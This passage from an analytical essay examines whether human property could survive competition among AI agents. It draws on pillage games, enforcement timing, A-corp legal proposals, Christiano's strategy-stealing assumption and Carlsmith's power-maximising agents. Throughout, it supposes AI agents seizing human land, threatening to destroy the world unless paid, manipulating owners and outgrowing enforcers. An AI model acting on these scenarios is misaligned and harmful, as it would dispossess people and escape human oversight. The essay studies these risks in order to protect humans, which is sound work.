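In other versions of the game, a group's power depends on its size as well as its wealth. Rowat and Kerber describe one in which each member adds a fixed amount to a group's power. If that amount is large enough, the bigger group always wins. With three players, two then take everything and split it equally. Eight billion humans might not be safe under this rule, because AI agents could copy themselves until they outnumbered humans.

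In Jung's version, players must gather in one place to combine their strength, so a group cannot rob two distant victims at once. But if the players can look ahead, the lasting divisions of wealth are the same as before, because the robbers can move from one victim to the next.

Weak protection can also prevent useful trades. In *Power and efficiency in production pillage games*, Jordan considers land that would produce more under a different owner. The current owners will refuse to sell if giving up the land would leave them too weak to make the buyers pay. AI agents that wanted to buy human land would therefore gain from a law that made their promises to pay believable.

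### Catching a taker in time

To stop one another from taking resources that humans hold, AI agents would have to notice early when one of them does it, punish that agent before it grows too powerful for them, and share the burden of punishing it.

The time available depends on how fast the taker grows. Suppose the enforcers have combined power E and the taker has T, and they can stop it at a tolerable cost only if they are at least m times as strong. If the enforcers' power doubles in time D_E and the taker's doubles in the shorter time D_T, they have to act within

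log₂(E/(mT)) / (1/D_T − 1/D_E)

The table assumes the enforcers must be three times as strong as the taker, which starts with either 1 or 10 per cent of the two sides' combined power.

| Taker's doubling time | Enforcers' doubling time | Time to act if taker starts with 1% | Time to act if taker starts with 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.1 years | 55 years | 17 years |
| 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | 19 months |
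| 1 week | 2 weeks | 10 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 1.5 days | 3 days | 15 days | 5 days |

A human court that took six months to reach a judgment would be fast enough for the first two rows but much too slow for the others. Other AI agents could act faster, but they would still have to agree on what counts as taking. Seizure by force is easy to recognise, but it is much harder to tell an ordinary purchase from one where the buyer threatened the human owner into selling.

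A single large seizure could make an agent too strong for the others to punish afterwards. In the earlier example of ten equal AI agents that together hold as much as humans do, an agent that takes everything humans own has 11 units, while the other nine have 9 combined. They would have to stop the seizure while it was happening. If humans instead had only a hundredth as much as the AI agents, the agent that took it all would grow from 1 unit to only 1.1, and the others could easily punish it afterwards.

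When humans own a large part of the world's resources, an agent that robs them becomes a danger to other agents, which gives those agents a reason to protect humans. They would have little reason to do so once humans own very little, because robbing them would hardly change the balance of power. A commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* proposed AI guards that would use few resources, but these guards would then need some motive other than fear of the taker.

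It is hard for agents to share the work of stopping a taker, an agent that seizes resources, even when the danger is clear. Suppose stopping one uses 20 units of resources and saves each of ten other agents 3 units. If all ten contribute equally, each gains 1 unit overall, but no agent would use 20 units alone to save 3. If only nine contribute, each gains less than 1 unit, while the tenth gains the full 3. Agents that leave enforcement to others therefore grow faster, and selection could remove the enforcers even if it never favoured takers directly.

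The enforcers could cover their costs by keeping what they confiscate. But this would give them a motive to accuse rich agents falsely, and to keep stolen human property instead of returning it. A regular levy on all agents would avoid both problems, if the agents could collect it from everyone. Even then, punishment would not deter an agent that does not value its own survival.

### A single authority

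One authority much stronger than everyone else could detect takers, punish them and collect the levy without having to persuade anyone. This authority might be a world government, an AI that many parties built together or an agent that had defeated its rivals. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* treats the last as plausible because an early breakthrough might give one AI control before any balance among rivals could form.

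An authority with that much power could also rob everyone. If Cedar's power were 8 instead of 5, it would have more than half the total of 15 and could expel both Ash and Beech. In Jordan's game, too, any player with more than half the wealth can take the rest. An authority that can defeat all the others together would respect property only if it wanted to or its builders had successfully designed it to.

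The main objection to Hanson from one commenter on *Prefer Law To Values* is that rulers used small advantages to oppress nearly everyone for 6,000 years, and that markets became fair only when people could stop elites from cheating. The commenter wants many AIs to compete with one another, under laws that prevent any of them from centralising power.

A weaker authority would be less dangerous. With 40 per cent of all power, it could defeat any one small taker but not everyone else together. To rob everyone, it would need helpers, who might refuse for fear of being next. But AI helpers would have no such fear if the authority proposed to rob only humans, so dividing power this way protects AI agents from tyranny better than it protects humans.

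Humans would have the most influence if they helped design the authority while AI agents still depended on them. If AIs later built an authority to represent themselves, it might enforce peace perfectly among them and give human owners nothing.

### Property that courts can take

Several recent legal proposals would use existing courts instead of a new authority. A court can imprison a human thief, but it has much less to threaten an AI agent with if the agent owns nothing. The proposals would let AI agents own property, partly so that courts could take it away.

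*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) compares AI agents to ships. A shipowner may live abroad or hide behind shell companies, so maritime law lets a court arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay a claim. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI that pays for its own servers and keeps working for years after its owner dies. If it harmed someone, a court could seize its operating capital or "arrest" its core software. The law could allow this without treating the AI as conscious or giving it a vote.

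Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, instead proposes giving such an AI a new owner. If nobody can trace the original owner and the AI runs on a large cloud service, it would belong to whoever first gained access to it and took custody. Governments or charities could offer bounties if capturing it was not otherwise worth the expense. Fagan mainly worries that ownerless AIs would spread because they avoid tax. For example, an untraceable AI that prepares tax returns can undercut a competitor that pays tax. Bounties are also a way to share the cost of enforcement, but AI agents could collect them too, and would gain resources with each capture.

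Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose property rights for AIs, which would give courts something to confiscate. But a court must also know which AI to punish, and AIs can copy themselves, merge and disappear. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. It would act only through a secure digital certificate, so every contract or payment could be traced to one A-corp and its human owners.

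The AIs that run an A-corp would need its money and computers for whatever they wanted to do. Arbel and colleagues therefore expect them to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, and to obey the law in order to avoid paying damages. Badly run A-corps would go bankrupt, and those that survived would each behave like a single agent with consistent goals.

Confiscation does little to deter an A-corp that owns almost nothing. Suppose one with 10 units of property tries to steal 100 and has an even chance of getting caught. If the court makes it return the loot and takes all its property, it still gains 45 units on average. It would expect to lose from the attempt only if it owned more than 100 units. If the courts caught nine thieves in ten, owning a little over 11 units would be enough to make theft a losing choice on average. The law could require each A-corp to hold that much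 capital, but the requirement would have to rise with the amount it could steal.

These proposals could also strengthen the selection they are meant to control. Unlike most of today's AI agents, an A-corp would own its earnings, spend them on more computing power and go bankrupt if it failed, so the A-corps that grew fastest would come to hold most of the resources. This selection would favour A-corps that obey the law if courts reliably made theft unprofitable, but otherwise it would favour those that steal and escape punishment.

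Courts can confiscate an AI agent's property only if banks freeze its accounts and cloud companies shut down its computers. While humans run those companies, a judge's order may be enough. Once AI agents run them, enforcement will depend on whether those agents obey an order to act against a customer on behalf of a human.

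## AI agents that compete on behalf of humans

If human owners had their own AI agents, as capable as any agent that tries to take their resources, they might not need AI judges or rival AI agents to protect them. Humans own nearly everything today, so if their agents stayed loyal, the agents trying to take from them would start as a small minority against a much richer majority. Christiano has argued that humans could then expect to keep roughly the share of resources they started with.

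### The symmetry argument

The argument depends on the assumption that for any strategy an unaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with those of humans) could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans can use an analogous strategy to gain about as much influence. This influence must be *flexible*, meaning that humans can decide later how to use it, because they do not yet know what they want in the long run. Christiano (2019) calls this the *strategy-stealing assumption*. "Stealing" is a term from game theory that means copying an opponent's strategy, not taking property.

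Suppose unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the rest. Christiano credits the researcher Jessica Taylor with the idea of dividing the humans into 99 groups that hold 1 per cent each. If every group is as good at gaining influence as the AI, all 100 contestants have the same expected share. Those shares must add up to 100 per cent, so each contestant can expect 1 per cent and humans together can expect 99 per cent. A clever plan would not help the AI, because every human group could adopt it too.

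The 99 per cent share that humans keep is only an average. If the contest had a single winner, humans would have a 1 per cent chance of losing everything. The argument also applies to humans as a whole, not to individual owners. If the AI's plan were to rob its neighbours, human groups could copy it by robbing theirs, and most of those neighbours would be human. So humanity could keep 99 per cent of all resources while many people lost their land to other people's AI agents.

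Christiano finds the assumption plausible because most ways of gathering resources work equally well whatever the resources are for. An AI that earns money for humans can copy one that earns money for itself and pay the proceeds into a different account. But some strategies work better for larger groups. An agent that favours partners who share its values does better when those values are common, so a majority can copy a minority's strategies, but the reverse is not always possible. Christiano concludes that the assumption is close enough to true to use as a starting point, though not strictly true. A large majority can also stop a minority from doing harm.

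In a comment on Christiano's essay, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah agreed that humans would probably keep their 99 per cent if they had solved alignment and did not fight one another. He was less sure how they would reach that position. He usually worries about people deploying AI without solving alignment. In that case, he would expect unaligned AI to gain most of the resources.

### Where copying fails

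Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail.

| Problem | Example | Christiano's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment is too hard | Every capable AI wants paperclips, so only someone who wants paperclips can use one | The most important |
| Values change between generations | A 16th-century noble cannot make later generations share his preferences | Much less worrying than other changes in values |
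| Institutions develop aims of their own | Organisations that pursue short-term measures of success outcompete the rest | Real, but less serious than AI alignment |
| Humans are physically fragile | An AI threatens to release a plague | Storing people for later revival would work, but most would hate it |
| Humans can be manipulated | An AI changes what an owner wants instead of killing her | Avoidable, but only by cutting off most contact with others |
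| Some values are easier to spread | A simple ideology wins more converts than a subtle one | More important than fragility, because it matters before AI is powerful |
| Bargaining rewards threats | A minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half | Possibly serious |
| Some agents are reckless | An agent uses a technology that might kill everyone | Probably minor |
| Some agents combine more easily | AIs with simple goals agree on a compromise and pool their resources | Probably minor |
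| Simulated worlds may matter | Decisions in simulated civilisations affect the outcome | Strange, but no clear reason for copying to fail |
| Humans also want other things | Humans spend most of their resources on life today | Mostly a one-time disadvantage |

Humans could lose far more in bargaining than their opponent's share of resources would suggest. Suppose an AI with 1 per cent of all resources demands half of the total and threatens to destroy everything if humans refuse. Humans can expect to keep more by refusing only if they think the AI is more than about 50.5 per cent likely to be bluffing. They cannot make the same threat, because carrying it out would destroy everything they care about.

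Human groups can more easily match the advantage of combining forces. If 99 groups cannot agree on what to do with their resources, they can hold a lottery that gives each an equal chance of controlling all of them. Each group's expected share stays the same, but the winner can act on a large scale. Christiano also suggests that groups could divide the gains from a joint project, or let members veto certain uses.

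The last row of the table is the most relevant to human property. If an unaligned AI with 1 per cent of resources uses all of them to gain influence, while humans use only a tenth of theirs, the AI ends up with nearly a tenth of the total influence. Christiano expects this advantage to arise only once, and thinks the majority might recover some of it by taxing savers. But he adds that some people also care how they acquire resources, and that an agent without such scruples could pull ahead. Refusing to rob humans is one such scruple. If the scruples were strong, he thinks copying would probably fail unless the majority agreed to crush anyone unscrupulous.

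Wei Dai, who suggested two of the problems on the list, doubts that an obedient AI could compete, because humans often misjudge what will serve them in the long run, and an AI that defers to those misjudgments will do worse than one that pursues its own goals. For example, an owner might refuse to let her agent sell a farm at a good price, or might give her savings to a persuasive rival. She might also not understand a complicated strategy well enough to approve it.

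Christiano replied that owners would not need to give such detailed instructions. They could ask an agent to acquire flexible influence and keep that influence under their control, and the agent would know as much as any rival about which resources were useful. Wei Dai objected that Christiano seemed to interpret owners' wishes as narrow and immediate when he argued that such agents were safe, but much more broadly when he argued that they could compete. Christiano said he meant what people would want on reflection. That answers Dai's objection, but an owner who cannot follow her agent's reasoning still has no easy way to check that it is working for her.

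Loyal agents help only people who choose to use them. Christiano worries that some people will hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

### Wasteful races and inherent disadvantages

Carlsmith accepts that biological humans will not be able to compete as workers, but he distinguishes the worker from the values that direct the work and from whatever those values protect. When parents hire a guard for their children, the guard does the work, the parents' values direct it, and the children benefit without fighting. AI agents could similarly defend human property.

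An AI's values might put it at a disadvantage even if developers could give it any other values just as easily. This is why Carlsmith separates wasteful races from competition with locust-like agents. An agreement can help countries in an arms race because they would all prefer smaller arsenals, but it does not help when one side is content to compete and its rival's values are a handicap.

A simple contest shows the difference. Suppose two AI groups have 50 units of resources each and race for an unclaimed star cluster worth 100. Each burns some of its resources in the race and wins a share of the cluster in proportion to what it burns. If the groups burn a and b units, the first ends up with

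50 − a + 100 · a/(a + b)

If both try to end up with as many resources as possible, each burns 25 units, wins half the cluster and ends up with 75. Neither can do better by changing how much it burns while the other still burns 25. If they agreed to burn nothing and split the cluster equally, each would have 100.

Now suppose the second group has *power-maximising values*, meaning that it wants growth and control for their own sake, and cares only about how much new territory it captures. It burns all 50 units. The first group's best response is to burn about 21, which leaves it with 59 units at the end and its rival with 71. The rival would reject an equal division, because it would capture only half the cluster instead of 71 per cent. If the first group also burned everything, the two groups would stay equal in size, but each would end up with 50 units, so the first would have less to use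 for its own purposes.

Carlsmith called such agents "locust-like", but regretted the name in the discussion after his talk and suggested "power maximizer" instead. He also acknowledged that they are a somewhat contrived case, chosen because no agreement can satisfy them, and that they may never arise. But they could develop gradually, if an agent that begins to value growth a little for its own sake gains a small advantage and its successors go further.

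Other values could handicap an agent even against rivals that do not value growth for its own sake. Carlsmith's examples include refusing to lie or steal, taking time to reflect, and avoiding strategies that cause suffering. A less scrupulous or less careful rival has options that an agent with these values rejects.

### Restraint towards human owners

Restraint towards human owners can fall on either side of Carlsmith's distinction. Suppose every AI agent would prefer humans to keep their land, but each takes some because it fears that a rival will take it first. An enforceable agreement would end this wasteful race, which resembles the one between colonial powers that claimed territory they would otherwise have left alone. But if some agents do not care whether humans keep anything, those agents have no reason to join such an agreement unless others pay or threaten them.

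Giving an agent resources in exchange for leaving humans alone could work even if the agent maximises power. Suppose humans hold 10 units that such an agent could seize without any loss to itself. If restrained agents gave it 10 equally useful units of their own, it could grow just as fast without taking the humans' units. But the restrained agents would lose 10 units in the humans' place, and other agents could then demand the same. The restrained agents could sustain these transfers when humans held a tiny part of the total and few agents made threats, but the transfers could ruin them while humans still held a large part.

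Carlsmith's list of disadvantages includes having to protect frail biological humans, which also lets rivals attack an AI through the person it serves. The AI has to keep that person alive and protect her from manipulation, or it may no longer know what it is supposed to do. An AI that wants paperclips can instead leave a dangerous place and build its factories elsewhere. Christiano notes that AI may also be vulnerable in a way humans are not, because it depends on complicated infrastructure that humans can live without.

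A human population needs a fixed amount of food and shelter, but the amount of defence it needs depends on the attacker. If a unit of defence can stop only one unit of attack, an AI agent guarding humans must keep adding defences as its rivals grow. If it can stop a hundred, the agent needs only a fifth of a unit to hold off a rival that attacks with 20. The competitive handicap of protecting humans therefore depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage.

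### Defence in space

A *defence advantage* exists when holding a resource requires much less effort than taking it. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk estimated an 80 per cent chance, roughly, that defence has the advantage in most respects in space. On that view, letting power-maximising agents compete freely would lose only about 20 per cent of the future's value on average. The commenter reasoned that objects in space are far apart and hard to reach quickly, so whoever arrives first can use a small fraction of the local resources for defence and hold off all but a much larger attacker.

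The estimate is a personal judgement without a detailed model. Carlsmith was surprised at how confidently people tell him that space warfare favours defenders. The same commenter raised the serious counterargument that the most efficient large structures might be unable to dodge attacks, so defending them would mean giving up much of their output. An attacker might also make a star explode or collapse other bodies into black holes. The commenter put the chance that agents could trigger vacuum decay at about 40 per cent, but did not count this against the defence advantage because nobody would gain resources from it.

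Even a strong defence advantage between stars would do little for someone who owns a farm on Earth, because her rivals would already be on the same planet. Her agent would need to secure a share of the solar system before distance could protect it. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* describes a hypothetical group that builds solar collectors while pretending to mine asteroids. The collectors would be about a millimetre thick and almost invisible from Earth if turned edge-on. In the essay's model of two builders, the first has about five times as much energy as the second after about 36 years, and might use it to destroy the second's collectors with lasers or missiles.

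The essay gives only about a 20 per cent chance that anyone could hide such a project, and even then not for long. A commenter also argued that radiation damage and the difficulty of sending power between planets make permanent control by one group less likely. If the project were discovered, agents acting for human owners could respond while the first group was still small, provided they were willing to build just as fast.

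The handicap would also be small if burning more resources added little speed. Raising a probe from 99 to 99.9 per cent of the speed of light takes about 3.5 times as much energy, but shortens a long journey by less than 1 per cent. Going from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent more than triples the energy again and saves less than 0.1 per cent of the time. Sandberg found that interstellar dust may limit speeds further. Power-maximising agents could still use the energy to send more probes or warships. Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* shows why colonists might waste resources in a race, but does not estimate what fraction of the total they would waste, which could be tiny.

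### Moving, living on little and waiting

Humans could make themselves easier to protect by moving away from places that AI agents want for industry. Their own agents would then not have to defend scattered farms and cities or keep the whole planet livable. Humans could also live on less, perhaps in a few well-guarded settlements. Christiano thinks people might accept physical isolation from danger fairly readily but would find it much harder to give up contact with one another to avoid manipulation.

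Many people would refuse to move, and those who agreed would be giving up the land that restraint was supposed to protect. They would do best to sell early, while their land was valuable to AI agents and their own agents could still enforce the terms. They could take payment in shares in industry or claims in space. This would let them keep their wealth without holding land that others wanted, although whoever took resources later might not honour the claims.

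Patience could remove another part of the handicap. A human's agent that reinvests everything will grow as fast as a power-maximising agent that does the same, even if the human eventually wants to spend her wealth on art and leisure. Paying her a modest fixed allowance in the meantime would set her agent back only slightly.

But waiting works only if it eventually becomes safe to stop. Once all resources have owners and are easier to defend than to seize, the human's agent can spend some of its share without losing the rest to rivals. If rivals can still attack, anything it spends on leisure leaves it weaker, so it must keep postponing that spending. A patient agent that postpones forever behaves just like a power-maximising one, and the human gets only the allowance from her growing wealth.

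### Whether values stop affecting success

The case for patience leads to a more general argument that agents' values will eventually stop affecting how well they compete. Agents with different goals need many of the same things, including energy, computers, knowledge and security. Less capable agents may fail to get them because they prefer leisure or plan badly. A sufficiently capable agent would notice that its preferences were putting it at a disadvantage, follow the most competitive strategy for now and pursue its own goals later. If all agents did this, selection could no longer favour one set of goals over another. The share held by each set of goals at that point would largely determine the future, so an early human majority could last.

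One objection is that an agent that improves itself or designs a successor must check that the new version has the same goals. An agent that accepts any powerful successor can skip these checks and experiment more freely. If checking slows growth by 5 per cent over the 44 doublings from humanity's present power use to the Sun's full output, the careful agent ends up about 22 per cent as large as its rival.

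Careful agents might therefore decide to check less. If an agent skipped the checks and lost 1 per cent of its resources to successors with different goals at each doubling, about 64 per cent of the resources would still serve its original goals at the end. That would be nearly three times the amount serving those goals if it had checked everything. In this example, checking is worthwhile only if it prevents losses of more than about 3.4 per cent per doubling. Competition could favour agents that tolerate some change in their values, and selection could then act on the resulting differences.

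AI agents may be able to avoid this problem with the error correction that Assadi described. Some theorists also expect advanced AI to keep its goals in a separate component, which it could leave unchanged while it improved everything else. Today's AI systems do not have such a component, and an exact copy of an old design may lose to a better one. The argument for separation is therefore much stronger if agents learn to check their successors without using many resources, but nobody knows whether they will.

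A single authority could also end the competition, but its parts might keep competing for influence within it. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require strong limits on power-maximising agents, even though those limits could lead to tyranny or stagnation. If such agents never became established, an agent's values would have less effect on its success, because the most extreme competitors would be absent.

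A more basic difficulty is that the argument concerns goals an agent can pursue later, whereas restraint is partly a limit on what it may do now. An AI agent that wanted humans to be rich in the distant future could take their land today, use it to outgrow its rivals and plan to repay them many times over. It would still care about humans after the competition, but they would have lost their property, and those who died before the repayment would get nothing. To protect present owners, their agents would need to treat consent as a limit on how they compete and accept any resulting disadvantage.
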